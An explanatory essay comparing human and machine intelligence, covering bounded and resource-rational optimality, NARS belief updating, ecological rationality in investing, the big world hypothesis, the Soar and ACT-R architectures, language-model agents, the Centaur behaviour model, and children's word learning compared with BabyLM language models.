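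Bounded optimality does not require the agent to have unlimited computation, but the designer still has to describe a small world by supplying the environments and their probabilities. If nobody thought of letters that stick together, the formula gives no weight to how a program handles them. Searching the whole set of programs is also hopeless for most tasks. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal programs for a simple class of agents, but they do not yet have the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. For more complex systems they propose a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which extends the way computer scientists compare the efficiency of algorithms.

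One argument for copying people is that a theory of rationality is useless for a machine with limited resources. The definition answers this argument without referring to people. But a designer also needs a place to start searching for a program. Russell and Subramanian suspect, without proof, that simple programs designed to find the right answer eventually may be poor starting points. They also expect that the best program may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Both views are compatible with starting from the human mind, since it evolved under tight limits on time and energy.

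### Are human errors a good use of a limited brain?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. Griffiths (2020) describes the puzzle behind it in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. Psychologists tend to see people as error-prone decision-makers, while computer scientists admire how efficiently people solve a very wide range of problems. Griffiths thinks both impressions are correct and that limited computing power explains both. It forces people to rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail, and it has made them very good at allocating the computing power they have.

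On this account, a rational agent chooses the computation c with the highest value of

max(a) E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of the action a that looks best after the computation, where u(x) is the utility of outcome x and the probabilities are the estimates the computation produced. The second term is the utility lost to the time and effort of computing. Suppose a traveller can pick a train at a glance and expect a utility of 8. Studying the timetable for a minute would raise this to 9 but lose 0.5 in time and effort, and studying it for ten minutes would raise it to 9.5 but lose 5. She should spend one minute, although she will sometimes miss a better train that a longer search would have found.

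The formula closely resembles Good's proposal, and it runs into the same difficulty if the agent has to solve it before every decision. It makes more sense as a test of habits that evolution or practice has already produced. Even then, a psychologist who adjusts the costs after watching someone's behaviour can make almost any mistake look optimal, so the theory makes risky predictions only if the psychologist fixes the costs beforehand.

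A builder should also consider whether the machine has the same limits as people. People who round numbers before multiplying them may be using their brains as well as possible, but a computer can multiply exactly in a tiny fraction of a second, so rounding first would serve no purpose.

### Reasoning with too little knowledge

Resource-rational analysis still relies on probabilities. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, looked for a logic that needed no assumed prior. His dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt under insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in this sense has finite memory and processing power, has to work in real time, and is open, meaning that new information or questions may arrive at any moment. Wang's program, NARS, treats every belief as revisable because later evidence may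 always contradict it.

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Wang gives the simplest case in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013). If the system has checked a statement n times and found it true m times, then

frequency = m / n

confidence = n / (n + k)

where k is a constant. With k = 1, four positive cases in five give a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. Four hundred in five hundred also give a frequency of 0.8, but the confidence is 500/501, or 0.998.

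*NARS as an AGI* explains k as a fixed distance into the future, counted in pieces of evidence. After four positive cases in five, one more case will move the frequency to either 4/6 or 5/6, a gap of 0.17. After four hundred in five hundred, it will move to either 0.798 or 0.800. The gap is always 1 minus the confidence, so confidence measures how little the next k cases can change the frequency. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang warns that high confidence does not mean the frequency is close to a true probability.

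NARS would record a frequency of 0.55 and a confidence of 0.99 for the fair coin that landed heads 55 times in 100 tosses. It summarises its experience without choosing from a list of hypotheses, so it avoids the mistake the Bayesian agent made in the previous section.

Wang (2011) argues that a single degree of belief lacks the information an agent needs to revise it. A Bayesian can reply that the agent can instead keep a probability for every possible bias of a coin, and that these probabilities also reflect how much evidence it has seen. If the agent starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then after 55 heads in 100 tosses it gives the next toss a 56/102 probability of heads, which is close to the observed frequency of 0.55.

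The remaining dispute is about the prior. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) describes the NARS formulas as a way to generalise from experience without unwarranted assumptions such as prior probabilities, and says one formula differs drastically from anything in Bayesian reasoning. But the difference may be smaller in practice, because the paper also reports that NARS and Probabilistic Logic Networks, a rival system based on probability theory, often give similar results when the underlying probabilities are very uncertain. NARS also makes its own assumption in the value of k. If k were 10 instead of 1, five cases would give a confidence of only 0.33.

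*DriftScript* (2026) presents a programming language for agents that use the logic of NARS, which now extends from simple statements about categories to plans and goals. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains that Wang's method begins with an ideal case, in which knowledge and resources are sufficient and every statement is either true or false, and then adjusts each part of that logic for a system without enough of either. Wang thus starts from an ideal, as the defenders of rationality do, and takes from people mainly the conditions under which they think. However, a well-defined logic is not evidence that a system using it is capable. A system with little time must also choose which of its many possible inferences to make, and the two numbers alone do not determine that choice.

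### When ignoring information helps

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton judge a rule by how well it suits the environment in which people use it, a standard called ecological rationality. In *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012), they contrast a firm that makes soup tins with one that makes flight control systems. The tin maker can use geometry to find the shape that needs the least metal. The maker of flight control systems faces a large world, because operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for anyone to prove that a design is the best.

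Investing offers a test of this idea. An investor who wants the best balance of return and risk can calculate the ideal share for each fund, but only after estimating how the funds will behave. For 25 funds, she needs 25 average returns, 25 measures of how much each fluctuates, and 300 measures of how pairs of funds move together. She could instead divide her money equally among the funds, which requires none of these estimates.

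Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two approaches in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They fitted a range of optimising methods to past returns from several sets of investments, then measured how the resulting portfolios did in later months. None of the methods, including several designed to cope with errors in the estimates, did consistently better than dividing the money equally.

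Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a standard formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average across many samples of data. Variance measures how much its answers change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Dividing money equally among the funds has some bias, because the funds differ, but no variance, because the rule ignores the data. An optimising method has less bias but may have so much variance that it does worse overall.

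Suppose the true average monthly returns of a group of funds typically differ from a known common average by 0.2 percentage points, while a fund's actual returns typically vary by 5 points from month to month. An investor who assumes all the funds are alike has an average squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. An investor who estimates each fund separately from ten years of returns has an error of 5²/120, or about 0.21, and would need 625 months of data, or about 52 years, to do as well as the first.

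A Bayesian who knew how much funds usually differ could beat both of them by moving each estimate most of the way towards the common average, which would reduce the error to about 0.034. The portfolio study is therefore compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but it illustrates how much that reasoning depends on a good prior, which is hard to find in a large world.

The success of dividing money equally among investments gives only indirect support to copying people. A computer can be programmed to follow the same rule, which does well because the data are scarce and noisy, regardless of who invented it. An investor with several centuries of data from a stable market would have good reason to drop it. Other human shortcuts may likewise suit the conditions in which people developed them and fail elsewhere.

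### A world too big to learn

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, propose the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore could not represent the best policy even with infinite data, according to *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), a summary of a talk by Javed from the Canadian research institute Amii. AIXI is the opposite case, since *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent of its kind has to be larger than its environment.

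The hypothesis changes what counts as good learning. Suppose a robot has room for only one number, which it uses to predict the temperature around it. Half the building is at 22 degrees and half is at 12, and the robot takes 20 readings in each half before it crosses to the other. If it always predicts 17, it is always wrong by 5 degrees. If it keeps replacing its number with the latest reading, it is wrong by 10 degrees on the first reading after each crossing and right otherwise, so its average error is half a degree. The robot does better if it never stops learning, even though the building never changes. Javed concluded that in big worlds the most promising methods are algorithms that need little computation and learn continually.

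*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing tests of continual learning for changing the task in unnatural ways and often failing to make the world much bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal solution, which is to place the agent inside its environment so that it is smaller by definition. Its example is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to the colours of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so some pattern of cells could be an agent.

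They then define a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's future inputs and actions. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that would produce them given the record of the past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

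Nobody can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the agent's own prediction errors. The score becomes the difference between the errors of a predictor that stops learning and those of one that continues. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this score is always limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

The second result follows closely from the choice of measure, because two predictors that have both stopped learning make the same errors, so the score falls to zero. The theorem would be more relevant to useful tasks if interactivity were a good measure of the ability to adapt, a link that Lewandowski and colleagues present as a speculative thesis. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A network with only linear layers kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave, and adding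 layers raised the score considerably. A network with the nonlinear units common in deep learning failed to keep its score up. The test shows a difficulty with continual learning, but without an outside environment it can't show which network would control a robot better.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that one could extract this model from the agent's policy. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. Where the world is too complex for an accurate model, nobody can guarantee that prior training will be enough, so the agent will have to learn some things while it operates.

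Lewandowski and colleagues accept that larger networks have been a major source of progress, but *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that greater capacity may not be enough when an agent meets environments larger than those it trained on. Its results favour agents that sort their experience into fewer categories. People also learn throughout life and ignore most details, but the arguments for both habits depend on how large the agent is relative to the world, so a designer could adopt them without studying people.

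### Different limits, different minds

Griffiths extends the argument from limits to human intelligence as a whole, attributing much of its character to limited time, computation and communication. A person has to learn everything in well under a million hours of experience, while developers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on over 400 billion words and fragments of words. Someone speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. People could not survive if they needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger, so they depend heavily on inductive bias, whereas the builder of a machine can often collect more data instead.

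Limited computation helps explain why people break problems into parts. Computers can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves, but the solutions fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, working through intermediate goals, such as completing one side, with methods that fit into a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien because the programs do not need a nameable goal for each move.

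People also can't copy what they know from one brain to another. Griffiths sees language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals as ways around this limit. A machine can pass on everything it has learned by copying its weights, so a group of machines may not need to teach one another.

Griffiths expects machines that lack these limits to show a different kind of intelligence. Russell and Subramanian's formula leads to the same conclusion, because changing the machine, M, can change which program is best, as it did for the mail sorter. Even if someone proved that the human mind makes the best possible use of a human brain, a different program might be best for a computer.

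Some resemblance between machine and human minds may come from the tasks themselves. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that, for certain families of tasks under uncertainty, an agent can perform well only if it has memory and a state that predicts what will happen next. If the tasks divide into separate groups, the agent's internal information must reflect that division. Training might therefore produce these features in a machine without anyone copying them from people. The theorems specify what information an agent must carry, but designers can still choose how the agent stores and processes it.

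A machine with little data can also acquire useful biases through metalearning instead of copying human ones. In metalearning, a program practises on many related tasks, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the program's starting weights so that it learns more from a little training on a new task. Griffiths compares adjusting the starting weights to evolution and training on each task to learning within a lifetime.

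He thinks that a machine would need to resemble a person most closely if it faced all three limits. A space probe far from Earth comes close to this, since it has little power, a slow radio link and few chances to learn from its mistakes. Most machines face only one or two of the limits. If a program has to learn a new user's tastes within minutes, its developer has good reason to study how people learn from a few examples, but no obvious reason to give the program a human memory.

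## Which parts of the human mind can be copied, and how closely?

A machine modelled on the human mind could copy the brain's wiring, neuron by neuron, or its functional organisation, known as cognitive architecture, which could run on different hardware. A more recent approach is to train a program on records of what people did in experiments, without copying the brain's inner workings. Copying the wiring requires the most detailed measurements but the least understanding of how thinking works.

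### The brain's wiring

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a brain in software so closely that the software behaves as the brain would. It requires a map of the neurons and synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. If it worked, nobody would need a theory of intelligence, because the copy would have whatever makes the original intelligent.

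In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons. In 2024, they finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A year later, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains over 500 million synapses. As of 2026, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain in this detail. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

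A map of the synapses in preserved tissue is not enough to copy a brain either, because modellers still have to estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They filled in much of the wiring from general data about types of cells and their connections, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

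Even simple skills are laborious to build out of simulated neurons. In *Cognitive Architectures*, Taatgen gives the example of hearing a sound and responding by speaking. One neural model needs an elaborate network to do this, while ACT-R needs only a few if-then rules.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, copy the mind's functional organisation. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022), Soar is based on the hypothesis that regularities above the level of neurons are enough to capture how the human mind functions. Soar is therefore an ordinary computer program with no simulated neurons. Its users have mostly built AI agents, including robots and computer game characters, while ACT-R's users concentrate on modelling human behaviour and relating it to brain regions.

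In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture called Sigma have in common. They first called the result a standard model of the mind and later the Common Model of Cognition. It covers only what researchers agree a humanlike mind must have. They also want people to build with it, and in *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* they advise anyone who wants a true artificial mind to start with a model of human cognition.

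The model has five main parts: perception, motor control, working memory, and two long-term memories. Suppose a household robot is making tea. When the kettle boils, perception adds that fact to working memory, which holds the robot's picture of its situation and goals. Procedural memory, which holds skills, compares its rules with working memory and selects a single action, such as looking up where the cups are. Declarative memory, which holds facts, finds the answer and puts it in its own part of working memory. On a later cycle, procedural memory can respond by sending the motor system a command to open the cupboard.

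Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, a figure that Silvey traces in *Leveling Up* to studies of human behaviour. Psychologists can therefore test a model built on the plan by timing people. If a model needs 40 cycles to do a sum, it predicts that people will take at least two seconds.

In the Common Model of Cognition, memories consist of symbols with numbers attached (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025, *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*). The numbers record things like how recently the agent used a fact or how useful an action has been, and they influence what the agent retrieves and chooses. The agent learns by adjusting these numbers, storing new facts, and combining several steps into a new rule. In addition to its overall structure, the model includes sixteen assumptions about how its parts work, according to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness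 onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025).

Some evidence for the model comes from brain scans. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) describes a study of 200 people doing seven different tasks, in which activity in different brain areas was correlated in a way that fits the model's modules and connections. This supports the broad division of labour, but the scans measure changes in blood oxygen that unfold over seconds, so they can't show whether the brain works in cycles of 50 milliseconds.

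Agreement between architectures is weaker evidence. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question the standard of proof behind the claim that architectures have converged. Their doubt is reasonable, because the designers have borrowed from one another. Laird acknowledges, for example, that Soar's method of ranking facts for retrieval comes from ACT-R. When two designs share a part because one borrowed it from the other, they provide only one piece of evidence that a mind needs it.

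The model also leaves a lot out. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls it "abstract, radically incomplete, and not directly executable". Laird and colleagues want to add metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, without building a separate module for it. Each existing module would report on its own state, for example that a search of memory has failed, and the agent would reason about the report as it reasons about anything else. In one of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe". It notices that the word is uncommon but feels very familiar, concludes that it was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle, and discards it.

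### How Soar learns a rule

Because nobody can run the Common Model itself, a builder has to choose an architecture that fills in the details. In Soar, one such architecture, a possible action is called an operator. Some rules propose operators, others set preferences between them, and others carry out the chosen one. Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences don't determine which operator to choose, or when no rule can carry out the chosen one.

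*Part V* of the official Soar tutorial uses the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross from the left bank of a river to the right in a boat that holds two. Cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. Partway through, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the right bank with the boat, and one of each is on the left. Someone has to take the boat back, and the crew could be one missionary, one cannibal, two missionaries, two cannibals, or one of each. Soar has no rule that favors any of these options, so it reaches an impasse.

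Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace in working memory, with the subgoal of choosing between the tied moves. There it tries the moves on a copy of the situation. Sending one missionary back leaves one missionary on the right bank with two cannibals, so Soar marks this as a failure and rejects the move in the original situation. Sending one or two cannibals also fails, and sending two missionaries undoes the previous crossing. The only move that makes progress is sending one missionary and one cannibal.

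Soar saves the result of this reasoning as a rule, a process called chunking. It works backwards from the rejection through all the rules that contributed to it and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules checked. These facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the rejection becomes its action:

If the boat is on the right bank with two missionaries and two cannibals, reject any move that takes only one missionary to the left.

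The next time this situation arises, Soar rejects the move immediately, without simulating the consequences. People seem to do something similar when practice turns a slow calculation into a habit.

In the tutorial's first version of the program, the rule for moving people handles missionaries and cannibals separately, without checking whether anyone else is in the boat. Chunking can use only the facts that other rules have checked, so Soar learns to reject every move that includes one missionary, even when a cannibal goes too, and the program can get stuck. Once the programmer adds the missing check, Soar learns the correct rule and solves the puzzle in the fewest possible steps.

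Chunking also preserves bad reasoning. The tutorial adds a rule of thumb by which Soar prefers positions with more people on the far bank. This speeds up the search when chunking is off but harms performance when it is on, because the rule of thumb is sometimes wrong and Soar turns its errors into lasting rules. Laird reports that a newer version of chunking ensures each new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but this doesn't help if that reasoning was mistaken.

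Soar's design offers a practical way to decide when thinking is worth the time, a problem that Good's proposal could not solve. Soar deliberates only when its existing rules leave a choice open, and a program can tell it to accept a rough answer if time runs short. This method takes little computation, but it is not optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense. Soar will act immediately on a rule that gives a definite but wrong answer, and it may deliberate at length over a choice that hardly matters.

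### How ACT-R remembers and forgets

An agent that has stored thousands of facts also needs a quick way to find the relevant one. ACT-R gives each fact a base-level activation, B, which measures how easily the agent can recall it:

B = ln(Σ t^(−0.5))

Here t is the number of seconds since one occasion when the agent used the fact, the sum covers every such occasion, and ln is the natural logarithm. The exponent, usually −0.5, controls how fast memories fade.

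Suppose an agent used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. These uses contribute 1, 0.32 and 0.10, which add up to 1.42, so B is 0.35. After another 100 seconds without use, the three uses are 101, 110 and 200 seconds old. Their contributions have fallen to 0.100, 0.095 and 0.071, which add up to 0.27, so B is −1.33. In ACT-R, the time to recall a fact is proportional to e^(−B) if nothing else affects its activation, so recalling this one now takes more than five times as long. If the activation falls far enough, recall will usually fail.

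Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. A single use of a memory contributes 1 after one second and 0.1 after 100 seconds, but takes nearly three hours to fall to 0.01. Facts connected with the contents of working memory also receive extra activation, so in Laird's example, someone canoeing down a river who hears the word "bank" is more likely to think of the river's edge than of a financial institution.

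There is also a rational argument for the equation that describes human memory. In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how often words came up in sources such as newspaper headlines. They found that the chance of a word appearing again depended on its past appearances in much the same way as recall depends on past use. In a memory that follows the equation, the facts most likely to be needed are therefore the easiest to recall.

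A designer could have reached a similar formula by studying newspapers instead of people. By the same argument, copying the human formula would sometimes be a mistake. An accounting program that sends invoices every 30 days needs last month's details most 30 days after it last used them, which is when the formula makes them hardest to recall.

### How much of the architecture is itself learned?

According to the Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge to it. In the river puzzle, a programmer supplied the legal moves, their effects and the test for failure. Taatgen, a researcher at the University of Groningen, argued in 2017 that this need for supplied knowledge is both an inconvenience and a serious problem for theories of the mind.

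Researchers usually treat an architecture as the innate part of the mind and everything in its memories as learned. But human babies can do very little at birth and acquire almost everything later, so an architecture with an empty memory is far from able to do most adult tasks. According to Taatgen, modellers fill the gap with whatever knowledge makes a particular model work, so two models built in the same architecture may be incompatible. He thinks the gap is especially hard to fill for language and social understanding, which depend on a lot of earlier learning.

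The learning mechanisms in the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R don't explain where the first rules came from. Soar learns a new rule by using other rules to resolve an impasse, and ACT-R combines two existing rules into one.

Taatgen suggests giving an architecture several levels, each of which learns by combining pieces from the level below. Neurons are at the bottom, followed by simple operations that take about 50 milliseconds, operators that take about half a second, goals that take several seconds, and whole tasks. Learning near the bottom requires a huge amount of practice. At the top, a person can learn a new task from one instruction because they already have all the pieces.

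Taatgen illustrates this with an experiment in which people see three instruction words, such as "same", "sweet" and "left index". They then see two more words, such as "grape" and "apple", and must press a button with their left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" is the same for both. Each instruction word is one of four options, so there are 64 possible tasks. People can do a task they have never seen before, and they are only slightly faster when it is repeated. In Taatgen's model, performing a new task means linking a few existing goals, such as comparing two answers and pressing a button.

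But the model also relies on a goal that he wrote specifically to interpret this experiment's instructions. He describes the goal as a stand-in for a more general process, so his model still has part of the gap he complains about. Silvey points out another gap at the lowest levels, where the Common Model does not fully explain how raw sensory data become the symbols that the rules use.

If Taatgen is right, a builder who copies the structure of an adult mind may be copying the results of years of learning. This could still save work, as Turing hoped, but those results might suit a human childhood better than the machine's circumstances. The argument does not show which parts of the mind are learned. Even a system with many levels also needs some fixed way of combining those levels.

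### Language models on the same plan

Language models offer another way to fill an architecture's empty memory, because they learn a great deal from text without anyone having to write rules. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers, Yao, Narasimhan and Griffiths presented CoALA, a framework that uses the older architectures as a plan for building agents around such models.

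A language model by itself turns one piece of text into another and keeps no record of the exchange. CoALA adds a working memory for the current task and three long-term memories. Episodic memory stores past events, semantic memory stores facts, and procedural memory contains the agent's program code and the language model's weights. The agent can act on the outside world, for example by clicking a link. It can also act internally by retrieving something from long-term memory, using the language model to reason about the contents of working memory, or storing something new. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, much as Soar does.

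An agent that books travel might retrieve the fact that its user missed a tight connection last year. Its language model could then reason that a 40-minute layover is too short. The agent would book a later flight and store the result for next time.

The resemblance to human memory is mostly in the layout. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), a well-known example of the kind of system CoALA covers, describes a simulated town of 25 characters controlled by a language model. Each character ranks its memories partly by how recently it used them, with a score that shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time. The score falls to 61% after 100 hours and to 0.7% after 1,000 hours. In ACT-R's equation, the contribution of a single use at 1,000 hours is still about a third of its value at 100 hours. The characters remember events, as people do, but they forget old ones much more completely.

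LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has since drawn on CoALA's three kinds of long-term memory in its documentation. Its LangMem library, released in 2025, can change an agent's procedural memory by rewriting the agent's instructions. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), Wray, Kirk and Laird look for gaps in agents based on language models by comparing them with patterns that recur in older architectures.

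### Centaur and recorded behaviour

In CoALA the designer decides which parts the agent has, whereas Centaur, a model that predicts how people will behave in psychology experiments, leaves the internal organisation to training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) collected a dataset called Psych-101, with more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wanted a single model for many kinds of behaviour, because most psychological theories cover only one. For example, they note that prospect theory, an influential account of how people make choices, does not explain how people learn, plan or explore.

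The team described each experiment in words and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on the descriptions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on more specialised data. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Given the history so far, the fine-tuned model, Centaur, assigns a probability to each possible next choice. If it gives the left machine 70% and the person chooses left, it scores better than a model that gave the left machine 50%.

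Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. The training data included other people from the same experiments, so the team also tested Centaur on unfamiliar experiments. It still did well when they replaced the story told to participants, changed the structure of a task, or moved to a new subject such as logical reasoning. Fine-tuning also made the model's internal activity match recordings of human brain activity more closely.

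Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that none of this shows that Centaur thinks as people do. They argue that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, and that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any. Lebiere is one of them, so they have a stake in a rival approach, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They point out that a good theory also rules things out. For example, ACT-R's equation doesn't allow a fact to become easier to recall just because time has passed, since every term in the sum shrinks as t grows. Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur, if trained on suitable data, could learn to predict people whose recall did improve that way as well as it predicts real people.

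They also think that the tests remove part of what made the original experiments difficult. In a go/no-go task, a person must press a button quickly for one signal and hold back for another. Psych-101 has about 150,000 such trials from 463 people, but Centaur reads a written description of each trial and is under no time pressure. Nobody had given the written version to people to see whether they behaved the same way. Centaur also doesn't predict how long a mental step should take, whereas the Common Model specifies about 50 milliseconds.

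People also keep learning during and after an experiment, but Centaur's weights stop changing when training ends. It can then respond to new information only if that information is in the text it is reading. Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur meets most of Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues reply that Binz's group confuses the training process, which can learn almost anything, with the finished model. Orr's group is also unconvinced by the comparison with brain activity, because nobody has worked out which parts of Centaur correspond to which systems in the brain.

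*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also challenges the inference that a system that matches human behaviour must match the mechanisms behind it. The inference is unsafe because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. For example, a person and a calculator both give 12 for 7 + 5. An observer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how long they take or what mistakes they make on harder sums.

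Orr and colleagues still value the dataset, and note that the published paper makes a weaker claim than an earlier draft, which presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. Centaur's predictions are useful even without a mechanism, because if it predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory is missing some regularity in their behaviour that psychologists can look for.

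A builder who wants a capable machine has less to gain from copying recorded choices, because the machine will learn people's mistakes along with their successes. It will also learn from a narrow group. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that most participants were educated and from industrialised Western countries, and that the team plans to quadruple the data and include a wider range of people.

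Most of these experiments are small worlds in Savage's sense, with the possible choices listed in advance. According to Orr and colleagues, participants apparently never had more than 32 options. Such experiments offer little evidence about how people cope when nobody has listed the options, and adding participants would not change that.

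## How could a machine learn its way up from a childlike start?

If an adult mind is largely the result of learning, as Taatgen argues, a builder could copy the mind at an earlier stage. In the developmental approach, the builder gives a machine some of a young child's abilities and ways of learning, and leaves the rest to experience. Turing's child machine was an early version. A newer argument for the approach is that children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model.

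### The gap between children and language models

Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). Even a talkative household therefore supplies at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, while developers routinely train language models on trillions. A person who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 821,000 years to hear as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, according to *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025).

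Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12.

The challenge's main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys to the shed are lost" and "the keys to the shed is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years of such work. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

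The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 65% on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and more data, up to 50 million words, did not help with that. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

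The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. A model may read the same text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. But a child can see what people are talking about and ask what they mean, while most of these models get only the text.

The 2025 BabyLM Challenge limited how many times a model could train on the same text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no new model in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The best new model averaged 39.0 across tests of language skill and human likeness, compared with 43.5 for GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, two new models scored 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best version of GPT-BERT.

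Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text from easy to hard. This was again the most popular approach, but changing the network or its training objective worked better. Training on speech addressed to children does not reliably help either. Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after learning from 4.3 million words of conversations with children as it did after learning from the same amount of Wikipedia. Giving a machine the language children hear therefore seems to achieve little if it doesn't learn from it the way children do.

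The 2026 BabyLM challenge added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe a model that ranked first in this track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They trained it on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. This is a good engineering result but weak evidence that a child's experience is enough, because the larger model had learned from far more text than any child hears.

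*Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained only on transcripts of what individual children heard in videos recorded when the children were 6 to 36 months old. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar. On tests of meaning and world knowledge, they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. Children may get much of that knowledge from seeing and handling things, which transcripts leave out.

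### Children learn faster as they go

Frank investigated whether children also make better use of what they hear. He analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. His model can be written as

odds of saying a word = c × t^κ

where t is the child's age and c depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, a word heard at age two contributes as much as one heard at age one. If κ is larger, later experience counts for more.

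Suppose a child has a 1% chance of saying "spoon" at 12 months. If κ is 1, doubling her age doubles the odds, so her chance at 24 months is about 2%. If κ is 11, it multiplies the odds by 2^11, or 2,048, so her chance is about 95%. Frank's estimates of κ for the children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. He then trained GPT-2 models on between half a million and 24 million words of speech to children, and found that κ for the models was about 1.

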